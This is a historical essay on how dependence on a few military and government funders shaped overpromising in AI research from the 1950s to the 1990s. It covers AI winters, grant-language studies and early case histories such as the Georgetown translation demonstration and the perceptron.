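# Funder pressure and overpromising in the history of AI, and the credibility of AI risk warnings

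## Who paid for AI research, and what is in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. From the late 1950s to the 1990s, AI research in the United States and Britain depended on a handful of government agencies, most of them military. Over the same decades, leading researchers repeatedly predicted results that did not arrive, and some sponsors withdrew their funding. AI researchers now warn that their technology could do great harm, and one reply is that a field with so many failed forecasts has not earned trust. That reply depends on the history of who needed whose money, what they said to get it, and how the disappointments affected the field's credibility. Credibility here means the weight an audience gives a statement because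 of who makes it, whether or not the statement is true.

### The funders

The first funding for AI research was private and small. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month summer workshop on what his proposal called "artificial intelligence". Robert Morison of the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. IBM and Bell Laboratories supported their own researchers' attendance. Neither the foundation nor IBM became a lasting patron. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, the workshop was the high point of Rockefeller spending on computer science, and an internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

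The military was already funding AI research before the Dartmouth workshop. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The Air Force had paid for nearly all of it through RAND, the research institute it had set up after the Second World War. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science funder, then paid for most of Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh until the early 1960s. The Navy also paid for the perceptron, an early neural network. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky began in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" from a laboratory that depended on military funds.

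Funding for AI grew sharply from 1962, when the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, began to pay for computing research at a few universities. IPTO was a new office of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s), which the Defense Department had founded in 1958. One IPTO project at MIT, Project MAC, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, so its annual AI spending was roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. Carnegie and Stanford became the other two main centres. In 1984 DARPA still supplied about $78 million of the $106 million that the federal government spent on AI research, according to the National Research Council's tables. In Britain the main public sponsor was a civilian body, the Science Research Council, and the leading laboratory was Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

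AI researchers had few other sources of funding, for reasons the historian Thomas Haigh gives in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, so a decision about one or two of them could disrupt the whole field. The work also needed expensive equipment because researchers were attempting things at the limit of what computers could do and wanted the largest machines available, as Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins*, an earlier column in the same magazine. And for its first few decades, AI produced nothing with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors. Haigh concludes that the field's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner".

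This is an inference from the structure of the funding, and it fits the 1960s only loosely. ARPA then supported its favoured groups without competitive review or asking for specific results, so it needed little persuading. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing*, their archival history of a later DARPA programme, that Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal by himself and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Demands for practical results grew after 1969, when IPTO gave AI its own budget line and had to defend it to the Pentagon and Congress.

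### Promises and setbacks, 1954 to 1993

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer turning some sixty Russian sentences into English, and the Georgetown linguist in charge predicted useful machine translation within about five years. In 1957 Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Translation failed first, and American money for it dried up after a damning report by a government-sponsored committee in 1966. In 1969 Congress confined the military to research with a direct military use, and in 1973 a sceptical review by the mathematician James Lighthill gave Britain's Science Research Council grounds for withdrawing support from Edinburgh.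 In 1976 DARPA let a five-year programme on speech understanding end without the planned sequel. Historians dispute whether these setbacks amounted to a general downturn. Money came back in the 1980s, with expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and with alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced in 1981. In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme on which it spent an extra $1 billion in pursuit of machine intelligence. Late in the decade the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed. By Roland and Shiman's account, Strategic Computing ended in 1993 with some remarkable technical successes but without machine intelligence. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that people in the field still worried about a "winter" in 1993–95.

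AI researchers use "AI winter" to mean a general bust, in which the field loses funding and standing after promised results fail to appear. The term was in use before the bust of the late 1980s. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 panel that discussed how to prevent an AI winter. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, asked how far researchers were themselves at fault for the mismatch between expectation and reality, and what part public naivety, the press and the funding agencies played.

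### Overpromising and its neighbours

McDermott's question requires two definitions. A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do now or will do by some date. Overpromising means stating a capability claim more strongly than the speaker's own evidence supports. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described how this happened around 1970. Researchers whose results had fallen well short of their first proposals to ARPA felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". They made these larger promises after seeing their own results fall short.

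An honest forecast that fails is a different matter. Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the 1984 panel that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the panel, and he doubted that fifty years would be enough. By his own account, he had believed the forecast, but he had also heard a good argument against it. His example shows how hard it can be to distinguish optimism from neglect of evidence.

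Others can also exaggerate researchers' claims after they are made. The National Research Council attributes much of the early excess to this, saying that researchers' bold visions "became magnified into excessive claims" on their way to the public. But the examples in its endnote are papers by Simon, Newell and Minsky, so the press was not solely to blame. Sponsors also promote research themselves. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan the agency used to seek money for its programme, held out the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. Researchers contributed forecasts to the plan, but the agency chose what to emphasize.

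Funder pressure means any way the need to win or keep a sponsor's money changes what researchers say, whether or not the sponsor asks for the change. The researchers Moravec described were under this pressure even if no official demanded a bolder proposal. Schank's forecast shows no sign of it. A false prediction reads the same whether or not funder pressure shaped it, so private letters, drafts and internal reviews are better evidence of that pressure than a count of failed forecasts.

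### Two kinds of warning

There are two kinds of warning about AI. A warning from capability is that AI will work so well that it becomes dangerous, for example by escaping human control. The American alarm over "cybernation" in the early 1960s was of this kind, because commentators feared that computers and automatic machinery would do so many jobs so well that mass unemployment would follow. A warning from unreliability is that AI will be dangerous because people will trust it with tasks it does badly. The DARPA plan describes a case that could support such a warning. A military radar was supposed to follow any manoeuvre by enemy aircraft, but when four aircraft approached together and suddenly split up, it wavered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. According to the same plan, defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

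A bust ought to affect these warnings in opposite ways. If machines keep falling short of what researchers predicted, people have some reason to doubt that machines will soon be powerful enough to escape control, and more reason to worry about trusting them with missile defence. So a finding that "concern about AI" fell after a bust would be hard to interpret without knowing which concern fell. The public of the 1980s did not always separate the two. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the 1984 panel that exaggerated fears were the "flip side" of exaggerated expectations. The fears he had met included that computers would make people superfluous and, combining both kinds of warning, that rigid, brittle machines would grow powerful enough to force everyone into conformity.

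### Four links

The funding history can have weakened present-day warnings only if four things are true: dependence on a few funders led researchers to inflate their claims, the inflated claims led to busts, the busts made people discount the risks of AI, and people still discount them for that reason. Garvey comes close to asserting the first three. In Garvey's account, Simon and Newell's forecasts helped to bring in ARPA's money and add to the alarm about cybernation. When the forecasts failed, ARPA cut its support, the alarm faded and the field lost its credibility. This sequence is plausible, but it does not establish that the earlier events caused the later ones.

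If dependence on funders influenced researchers, we would expect them to tell sponsors things they would not say elsewhere, or to make bolder claims as a grant came up for renewal. In at least one suggestive case, Robert Kahn, who directed IPTO in 1983, agreed to supply the dated forecasts for the Strategic Computing plan only if the document named no author. Roland and Shiman attribute this partly to embarrassment and partly to jealousy of a colleague, so the evidence is ambiguous. Equally bold claims from people with no grant at stake would count against a link between funding and overpromising. Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, forecast in 1949 that computers would soon match the human brain. In January 1956, Simon told a class of students, who had no money to give him, that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas.

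Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and much of computing depended on it. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that forecasts about computer graphics and databases, like those about AI, were too optimistic, but that engineers eventually met and surpassed them. If the same agencies funded these fields and AI, the difficulty of the problem may explain AI's failures better than the source of its money does.

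If broken promises caused the busts, sponsors should have given them as the reason at the time, in their own papers as well as in researchers' memoirs, and the cuts should have fallen hardest on those who had promised most. The panellists of 1984 disagreed even about how broken promises would affect funding. Drew McDermott's worst case was a backlash in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", though he thought it unlikely. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would give up on AI; he expected them to become better informed and carry on. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA said that practically every computing project he had reviewed in about three years at a Navy command had run into trouble, and that the government kept buying because some succeeded. These two reassurances came from men with a stake in AI's continued support, but Ohlander was describing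 a sponsor's actual behaviour.

The link between promises and busts would also be weaker if funding was cut for other reasons. The 1969 restriction may be one such case, because Congress aimed it at the military's influence over university science during the Vietnam War and it covered every discipline. If budgets did not fall in a given period, there would be no link for that period at all.

It is harder to establish that busts made people discount AI risk, because that claim concerns what people thought. The best evidence would be someone who took a danger seriously before a bust and dismissed it afterwards, citing the failed promises. A drop in concern that began before the bust, or that had some other explanation, would count against the claim. A bust also could not have reduced concern in a group that had never worried about AI. Alarm over cybernation, for example, faded in the late 1960s.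 Garvey argues that this happened because the machines did not appear, but American unemployment also fell below 4 per cent in those years, which would have calmed fears about jobs whatever computers could do.

Showing that past overpromising still leads people to discount AI risk warnings would require evidence from long after the failures. Sceptics might still cite those failures as their reason, or researchers who lived through a bust might rate the danger lower than equally expert newcomers do. Comparisons by age can mislead, however, because surveys of AI researchers miss people whom a bust drove out of the field. Opinions that changed quickly with the performance of current systems would be evidence against a lasting discount. So would signs that audiences had forgotten the failures, and the early 1980s provide some evidence of this. Within about a decade of the disappointments of the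 1970s, American officials committed $1 billion to Strategic Computing, partly because Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and others had warned them that Japan was about to make intelligent machines work.

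## How dependence on a funder can inflate claims: models and measurements

A researcher who needs a grant renewed has a reason to describe the work favourably. It is harder to explain how a whole field could make bolder claims as its results fell further short. Four mechanisms could produce that pattern: researchers promise more in each new proposal, funders select the boldest applicants, each sponsor in a chain must persuade the next, and promises become obligations.

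### Four ways to inflate a claim

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI includes Hans Moravec's account of escalating promises, which Garvey quotes at length. Moravec described "a web of increasing exaggeration", in which researchers who had fallen short promised more the next time. Promising less would have meant admitting to the sponsor that the earlier promise was wrong. Each promise therefore had to be at least as large as the last, and the gap between promise and result could widen even while the research advanced steadily. Moravec added that ARPA felt "duped" and cut some contracts to almost nothing, though confirming the cuts would require budget records.

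Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, so he was describing proposals that his seniors wrote, and Crevier published the account some twenty years after the events. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had more direct experience and spoke earlier. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), which reviews old predictions for a grant-making organisation, quotes the remark. Both men describe escalating exaggeration, but Winston suggests that scarce money caused it, in which case it should ease when money is plentiful. If old promises caused it, as in Moravec's account, exaggeration should continue until someone admits that those promises have failed.

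Selection can inflate claims even when no applicant exaggerates. Suppose five equally good laboratories apply for one grant, and any of them would solve 10 problems with the money. Their forecasts are honest but vary around 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A funder who cannot check the forecasts picks the highest, which will average 12.3, or 13.7 with twenty applicants. The funder will usually be disappointed. A funder who understands this effect can mark down the winning forecast, but one who does not will keep giving money to the most optimistic people in the field, who then train most of its students.

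The officials who choose among proposals usually depend on sponsors of their own. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA told the 1984 panel on the "AI winter", in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, that Strategic Computing would not have started without the "enthusiastic endorsement" of the agency's head. He also said that, from what colleagues had told him, DARPA's speech-understanding programme ended in the 1970s for political reasons, because officials sacrificed it to newer things they wanted to do. Officials who depend on such support need claims that will impress people who know less about the technology, and qualifications are easily lost as those claims are passed up. DARPA's 1983 plan placed the country "at the threshold of a new generation of computing technology". War on the Rocks' *‘It’s Either a Panda or a Gibbon’*, an article on AI winters, quoted that passage 35 years later. Officials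 inside the agency had quarrelled over how much to promise, so researchers' ambitions were only one source of that language.

Harro van Lente, a sociologist who studies expectations about technology, argued in the 1990s that promises turn into requirements after a sponsor accepts them. Once budgets, schedules and rival programmes depend on a promise, the people who made it have to deliver. Roger Schank described the same change in his own field in 1984, when he told the panel that "because we have promised so much" it had to produce working systems. He had believed his own ten-year forecast, so this can happen to honest forecasters too.

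Nik Brown and Mike Michael wrote in 2003 that people close to a technology are often less certain about it than people who follow it from some distance. A sponsor may therefore believe a forecast more firmly than the researchers who made it. In a 2006 review of this literature, Mads Borup and colleagues treated expectations as both a cause and a consequence of research. Pierre-Benoît Joly has noted that this process is limited because a promise must seem radically new to attract support and credible to keep it, and these requirements conflict.

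### Two laboratories and three rounds of funding

A second invented example shows when inflating promises brings in more money. In each of three rounds, a funder divides $1 million between two laboratories. Each laboratory will solve 10 problems a round, whatever its share of the money. The honest laboratory always promises 10, while the inflating laboratory begins by promising 15. The funder divides the money in proportion to the promises, so the inflating laboratory gets 60 per cent (15/25) in the first round. If both had promised 10 every time, each would have collected $1.5 million over the three rounds.

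| Funder's rule (all numbers invented) | Inflating laboratory's promises | Its share in each round | Its total | Honest laboratory's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks results | 15, 15, 15 | 60%, 60%, 60% | $1.80m | $1.20m |
| Discounts promises by the last shortfall; laboratory escalates | 15, 22.5, 33.75 | 60%, 60%, 60% | $1.80m | $1.20m |
| Discounts promises by the last shortfall; laboratory turns honest | 15, 10, 10 | 60%, 40%, 50% | $1.50m | $1.50m |
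| Checks after round one and penalises a miss | 15, then any | 60%, 25%, 25% | $1.10m | $1.90m |
| Checks after round two and penalises a miss | 15, 15, then any | 60%, 60%, 25% | $1.45m | $1.55m |

Checking alone does not remove the advantage of inflating promises. Suppose the funder multiplies each new promise by the fraction of the last one that the laboratory kept. After round one, the inflating laboratory has kept 10 out of 15, or two thirds. If it now promises an honest 10, the funder counts that as 6.7 and gives it 40 per cent of the money. If it promises 15 again, the funder counts 10 and gives it half. To hold on to 60 per cent, it must promise 22.5 in round two and, having kept only 10 of that, 33.75 in round three. This is the escalation Moravec described. An honest promise straight after an inflated one loses the laboratory money, and to keep its share it must make each promise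 50 per cent larger than the last.

A penalty works better if it is likely and prompt. In the fourth row, the funder compares promises with results after round one and gives any laboratory that missed its promise only a quarter of the money from then on. The inflating laboratory earns $1.1 million in total, compared with $1.5 million if it had been honest. If the funder never checks, it earns $1.8 million. Inflation therefore pays on average if the chance of a check is below about 43 per cent. If the funder can check only after round two, the laboratory has already collected two inflated payments, and inflation pays unless the chance of a check is above about 86 per cent.

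Competition can also inflate claims without benefiting anyone. If both laboratories promise 15 and the funder never checks, each gets half the money, as it would if both were honest, but the public hears a total of 30 when the true total is 20. If only one laboratory returned to honesty, its share would fall to 40 per cent.

Early AI forecasts were hard to check before funders had to decide on renewals. Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions were for the next ten years, during which a two- or three-year grant would come up for renewal several times. The example leaves out two practical effects. Real funders stop believing a number that grows too large, which is Joly's point about credibility. Funding also helps research progress, so a laboratory that wins it with an inflated promise may fulfil part of that promise.

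### Promotional language in grant applications

Researchers have measured promotional language most thoroughly in present-day medicine. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts from projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1985 and 2020. They took the adjectives whose frequency had changed between the first and last years, read examples in context, and picked out 139 that a writer could usually delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information, such as "novel", "crucial" and "groundbreaking". The share of abstracts containing at least one of these words rose from 72 per cent in 1985 to 97 per cent in 2020, and their total frequency roughly doubled. For the 130 words that became more common, the average increase was 1,378 per cent, but that figure is so high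 mainly because some words were almost absent in 1985. "Sustainable", for example, occurred once that year and rose by 25,157 per cent.

All those applications had succeeded, so they could not show whether the promotional words helped. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) includes rejected proposals as well. It covers 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 that staff of one American university sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation. It counts the same 139 words and controls for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants and for the length and style of the proposal. In the Danish data, one percentage point more promotional words went with about 46 per cent higher odds of funding. A one-point increase is large, since a typical proposal has only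 one such word in a hundred. The predicted chance of success rose from 11 per cent for the least promotional proposals to 21 per cent for the most promotional.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results for more than 11,000 medical proposals, with odds ratios of 1.47 for the Danish foundation and 1.51 for NIH. The study used the same data sources and involved most of the same researchers, so it adds little independent confirmation. In the unadjusted figures, promotional words made up 0.93 per cent of funded NIH proposals and 0.89 per cent of rejected ones, a difference of two words in a proposal of 5,000. An applicant's academic record and earlier grants explained far more of the outcome.

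Qiu and colleagues also found that the youngest applicants used about 50% more promotional words than the oldest, and that applicants asking for the most money used more than those asking for the least. We would expect both patterns under funder pressure, because a young researcher with few other resources depends more on the next grant. But a generational change in writing habits could explain the difference between age groups equally well.

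These correlations do not establish that reviewers reward the words themselves, because promotional language may accompany better proposals. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional language tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways and, if funded, to produce papers in more highly cited journals. However, their measure of novelty did not predict funding from the Danish foundation, so novelty alone cannot explain why promotional language did. When they replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, a language model scored most of the proposals lower for positive sentiment, but this does not show how human reviewers would have responded. A direct test would give human reviewers different versions of the same proposal.

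Sponsors use this language too. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) searched 16,495 NIH funding announcements for the 139 adjectives from their earlier study of applications. They found 138 of them, and their combined frequency rose by 41 per cent between 1992 and 2020. For 55 words the trend in announcements tracked the trend in applications, most closely for fashionable ones such as "impactful", "scalable" and "transformative". Applicants may be repeating what the agency asks for, which would fit the idea of a chain of sponsors. But two series that both rise over thirty years will often correlate, and Millar and colleagues did not match individual announcements to the applications that answered them.

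A funder has to judge work that nobody has done yet, whereas a patent examiner can compare each claim with earlier inventions. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, analysed 2.7 million American patent applications with a similar list of words. Among otherwise comparable applications, the fifth with the least promotional language won patents 5.5 percentage points more often than the fifth with the most. The two-laboratory example would lead us to expect this result, but the study is an imperfect test of how checking affects promotional claims. Applications with more promotional language scored slightly higher for novelty, so examiners were not simply rejecting weak inventions. In electrical technology, the largest field, applications with more promotional language were slightly more successful.

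The study closest to AI compares what researchers tell funders with what they tell colleagues. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (Wang and Sun, 2026) matched 400 abstracts of funded grants from the United States and China with papers that came out of them. A language model scored each text from 1 to 10 for visionary, policy-facing language, and two human raters who checked a fifth of the sample broadly agreed with its scores. AI grants scored well above cancer grants in both countries. Scores were much lower in the papers than in the grants, and the drop was larger for AI.

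Funder pressure would produce this difference between audiences, but part of it comes from the type of document. A proposal has to explain why future work would matter, while a paper reports finished work, so some visionary language would disappear even if no money were at stake. Wang and Sun also chose the most cited paper from each grant, which leaves out projects that produced little.

Some of the language seems to carry over into publications. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found that 133 of the 139 adjectives became more common between 1985 and 2020 in 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded research, and that most followed the trend in grant applications. This is compatible with Wang and Sun's result, because papers can be plainer than the proposals behind them while both become more promotional over time. Funders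 need not be the cause, though, since journals and universities also reward promotional language. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* names one such reward in its title, and citations help researchers' careers whoever pays for the work.

Counts of adjectives are also a poor measure of overpromising. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) gives formal guidelines for deciding whether an adjective in an NIH application is promotional, because the same word can be hype or plain description depending on the sentence. A capability claim can also be extravagant without using any of the counted words. Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years contains none of the 139 adjectives.

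### Other explanations for the early forecasts

Simon and Newell defended their forecasts as a public duty. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that the predictions were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing", they replied that they wanted intellectual leaders to prepare for developments "only a decade off". Garvey, who reports the exchange, credits the forecasts with bringing in ARPA's money. That is doubtful, because ARPA did not begin funding AI on a large scale until five years later. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, and Carnegie, where Simon and Newell worked, at first received much less, as Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. If ARPA had simply rewarded the boldest promises, Carnegie should have done better. But Simon and Newell already depended on Air Force and Navy money, and their audience in 1957 had close military ties.

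They and their colleagues also had a theory that made optimism reasonable. According to a later book by Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. Programs were already playing games and proving theorems, so on that theory the hardest part of the work had begun well.

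Early successes misled researchers because small problems concealed the main difficulty. A program that considers ten possible moves at each step has 1,000 sequences to examine after three steps and 10 billion after ten. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. The 1982 *Fortune* article that quoted Winston used the name "first-step fallacy" for the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. The theory that explains why many AI problems are hard in this way did not exist in 1957, so Simon and Newell could not have used it in their forecasts. Haigh reports that when AI researchers later applied it, they found that nearly all their central problems belonged to a class for which nobody had an efficient general method.

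Other well-informed people were more cautious about the same programs. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, stressed the limits of current AI programs. John McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, who had taken part in the Dartmouth workshop, said there that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". Muehlhauser, who reprints the exchange, thinks that an analyst who had spent more than a week on the question in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. Bell Laboratories belonged to a telephone company and did not depend on AI grants, so funder pressure could explain the contrast, but so could an honest difference of judgement. The early optimists may have neglected evidence they had without meaning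 to mislead anyone.

Journalists may have invented some of the best-known claims. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contains several plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

ARPA's early generosity is harder to reconcile with the idea that funder pressure inflated claims. In Haigh's account, big contracts were "awarded on a handshake," so researchers had little need to compete by making the boldest proposal. If demands for results caused exaggeration, the boldest claims should have come after 1969, when those demands grew.

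The published forecasts show the opposite. According to Muehlhauser, AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts after that discussed the prospect of human-level machines within the next few decades. The collection of predictions he examined includes only three forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec.

This is evidence against funder pressure as the main source of the grand early predictions, but weaker evidence against Moravec's account of escalation, which concerns proposals to ARPA. In a proposal, a laboratory describes what it will do with the next grant, and it could stop predicting human-level machines while still exaggerating how well its next program would understand speech. The failures of the 1960s may also have led researchers to avoid distant forecasts in public without changing what they wrote to sponsors. Checking this requires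 comparing the proposals and contracts with what the laboratories delivered.

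## Programme archives, 1954 to 1976: translation, the perceptron, problem solving and speech

Historians have reconstructed four early programmes in enough detail to compare what people promised with what they had shown. The historians worked mainly from press releases, published papers and interviews, so more is known about what researchers told the public than about what they wrote in grant proposals. The histories also cover who paid for the work and how each sponsor responded to the results.

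### Machine translation

The demonstration that made machine translation famous began as a private venture. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, credits the idea to Léon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. A Defense Department official said there that he expected his department, and probably other agencies, to fund such work. But Dostert first approached Thomas Watson of IBM, a friend since the 1930s, who agreed to collaborate.

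On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and number codes determined which one the program printed. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next entry, which was the word's ending. If the ending was *-a*, the program printed "angle", and if it was *-ya*, it printed "coal". Other codes made the program swap two words or leave one out. It checked only neighbouring words and did no grammatical analysis.

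Hutchins has pieced together 65 sentences that the system translated. None was a question or a negative, and none had more than one clause. Most concerned chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil", and the program could have translated many more of that kind with a larger dictionary. The newspapers preferred the sentences on politics, law and military affairs. The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin had written dictionary codes specifically for those sentences, and Hutchins sees no way the program could have been extended to cover such subjects in general. Members of the Georgetown group later denied that they had fixed the demonstration. The program did run and apply its rules, but about a third of its output relied on these tailored codes and so was weak evidence of what it could do with other sentences.

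In IBM's press release, Dostert said that electronic translation might be an accomplished fact "in important functional areas of several languages" in "five, perhaps three, years". He cautioned that it was not yet possible to put in a Russian book and take out an English one, and he called the experiment only a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, an estimate for which the experiment's six rules and 250 words gave almost no basis. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said that the company would design a special translating machine, to be ready in three to five years.

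Most newspapers repeated the forecast, often word for word. Very few reported a less encouraging remark in the same release, that even this small piece of translation had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. The *New York Herald Tribune* went further than the researchers and predicted that the machine would eventually understand a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and went home to do housework, choosing the right senses of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins found no evidence that Dostert or Garvin had said this, and thinks the journalist probably made the prediction himself.

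Government money followed at once. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown some $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million, through the National Science Foundation. The Georgetown researchers studied the demonstration's coding scheme for a few months, then abandoned it and started again with other methods. The CIA had therefore been impressed by a technique that its own grantees did not think worth developing. Hutchins believes that attracting such funds was probably Dostert's main purpose. Of the four programmes, this is the clearest example of a capability claim that brought in money, but Dostert was also a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, which is another possible explanation for the funding.

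In April 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the machine translation research they had sponsored. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had argued with McCarthy about AI programs in 1961, and its members included two former translation researchers who had lost faith in the field. The committee's report of November 1966, which Hutchins (1996) examines in *ALPAC*, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside output from four newer systems, noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins considers this comparison unfair, since the newer systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. Still, it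 shows that the committee was judging newer systems against the demonstration twelve years later, and that it cited disappointed expectations in writing as a reason for its conclusion.

The committee's other reason, unrelated to promises, was that it thought the government had enough human translators. One federal service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in a month. An Air Force centre took 109 days to deliver a machine-translated document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards, while outside contractors could do the job in as little as 65. Uncorrected machine output took about twice as long to read as a human translation, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The committee wrote of trying to meet a "nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", and better research results would have answered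 only half of that complaint.

The committee put federal spending at $20 million over ten years, but that figure includes linguistics, conferences, the committee's own costs and a good deal of military computer equipment. Hutchins estimates that translation research in the United States received nearer $12–13 million. The report was also a less clear-cut turning point than its reputation suggests. Several projects had already ended, at Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at Texas until 1975. But large-scale American funding did stop for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about an interest in the subject.

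### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, began work on the perceptron as an internal project, and the Office of Naval Research took over its support in July 1957. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design in his laboratory's magazine. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of "association units", which produce one of two responses. A unit gains strength whenever it is active. If the experimenter shows the machine many squares and forces the first response each time, then among the units that produce that response, those that squares tend to activate grow stronger. A new square will activate many of the same units and so will probably get the same response, without anyone having to program a definition of a square.

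In July 1958 Rosenblatt and Marshall Yovits, who managed the project for the Navy, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The machine did not yet exist, so they simulated it on a Weather Bureau IBM computer. They showed it squares on the left or right of a field, and it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, points out that this was a simple task, because the perceptron classed two images as similar if they overlapped on its "retina". In Olazaran's view it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size if they appeared at random on either side. Rosenblatt was more hopeful and calculated that a small perceptron, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new shape correctly 85 per cent of the time.

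The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to a second report in the paper, Rosenblatt himself made milder predictions. He said later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that after one more, difficult step they would translate speech from one language into another.

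Like the newspaper reports, Rosenblatt's own article, published that summer, mentions recognising speech and handwriting and, one stage further off, automatic translation. It also suggests automatic pilots and a robot passenger for space flights, but does not list walking, reproduction or consciousness among the applications. Rosenblatt then wrote that such speculation "cannot really be evaluated at this time" and that nobody should expect practical applications in the immediate future, cautions that the newspapers did not report.

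He was less careful about what he had already achieved. The article presents one type of perceptron as the first artificial system that could sort its surroundings into classes and form its own concepts of them without anyone training it. That claim rested on a mathematical theorem. The simulations to test it were still running, and the machine was a year from completion. In 1959 Rosenblatt wrote that the perceptron was "capable of having original ideas". He made these claims in his own writing, not through journalists, and they went further than his evidence.

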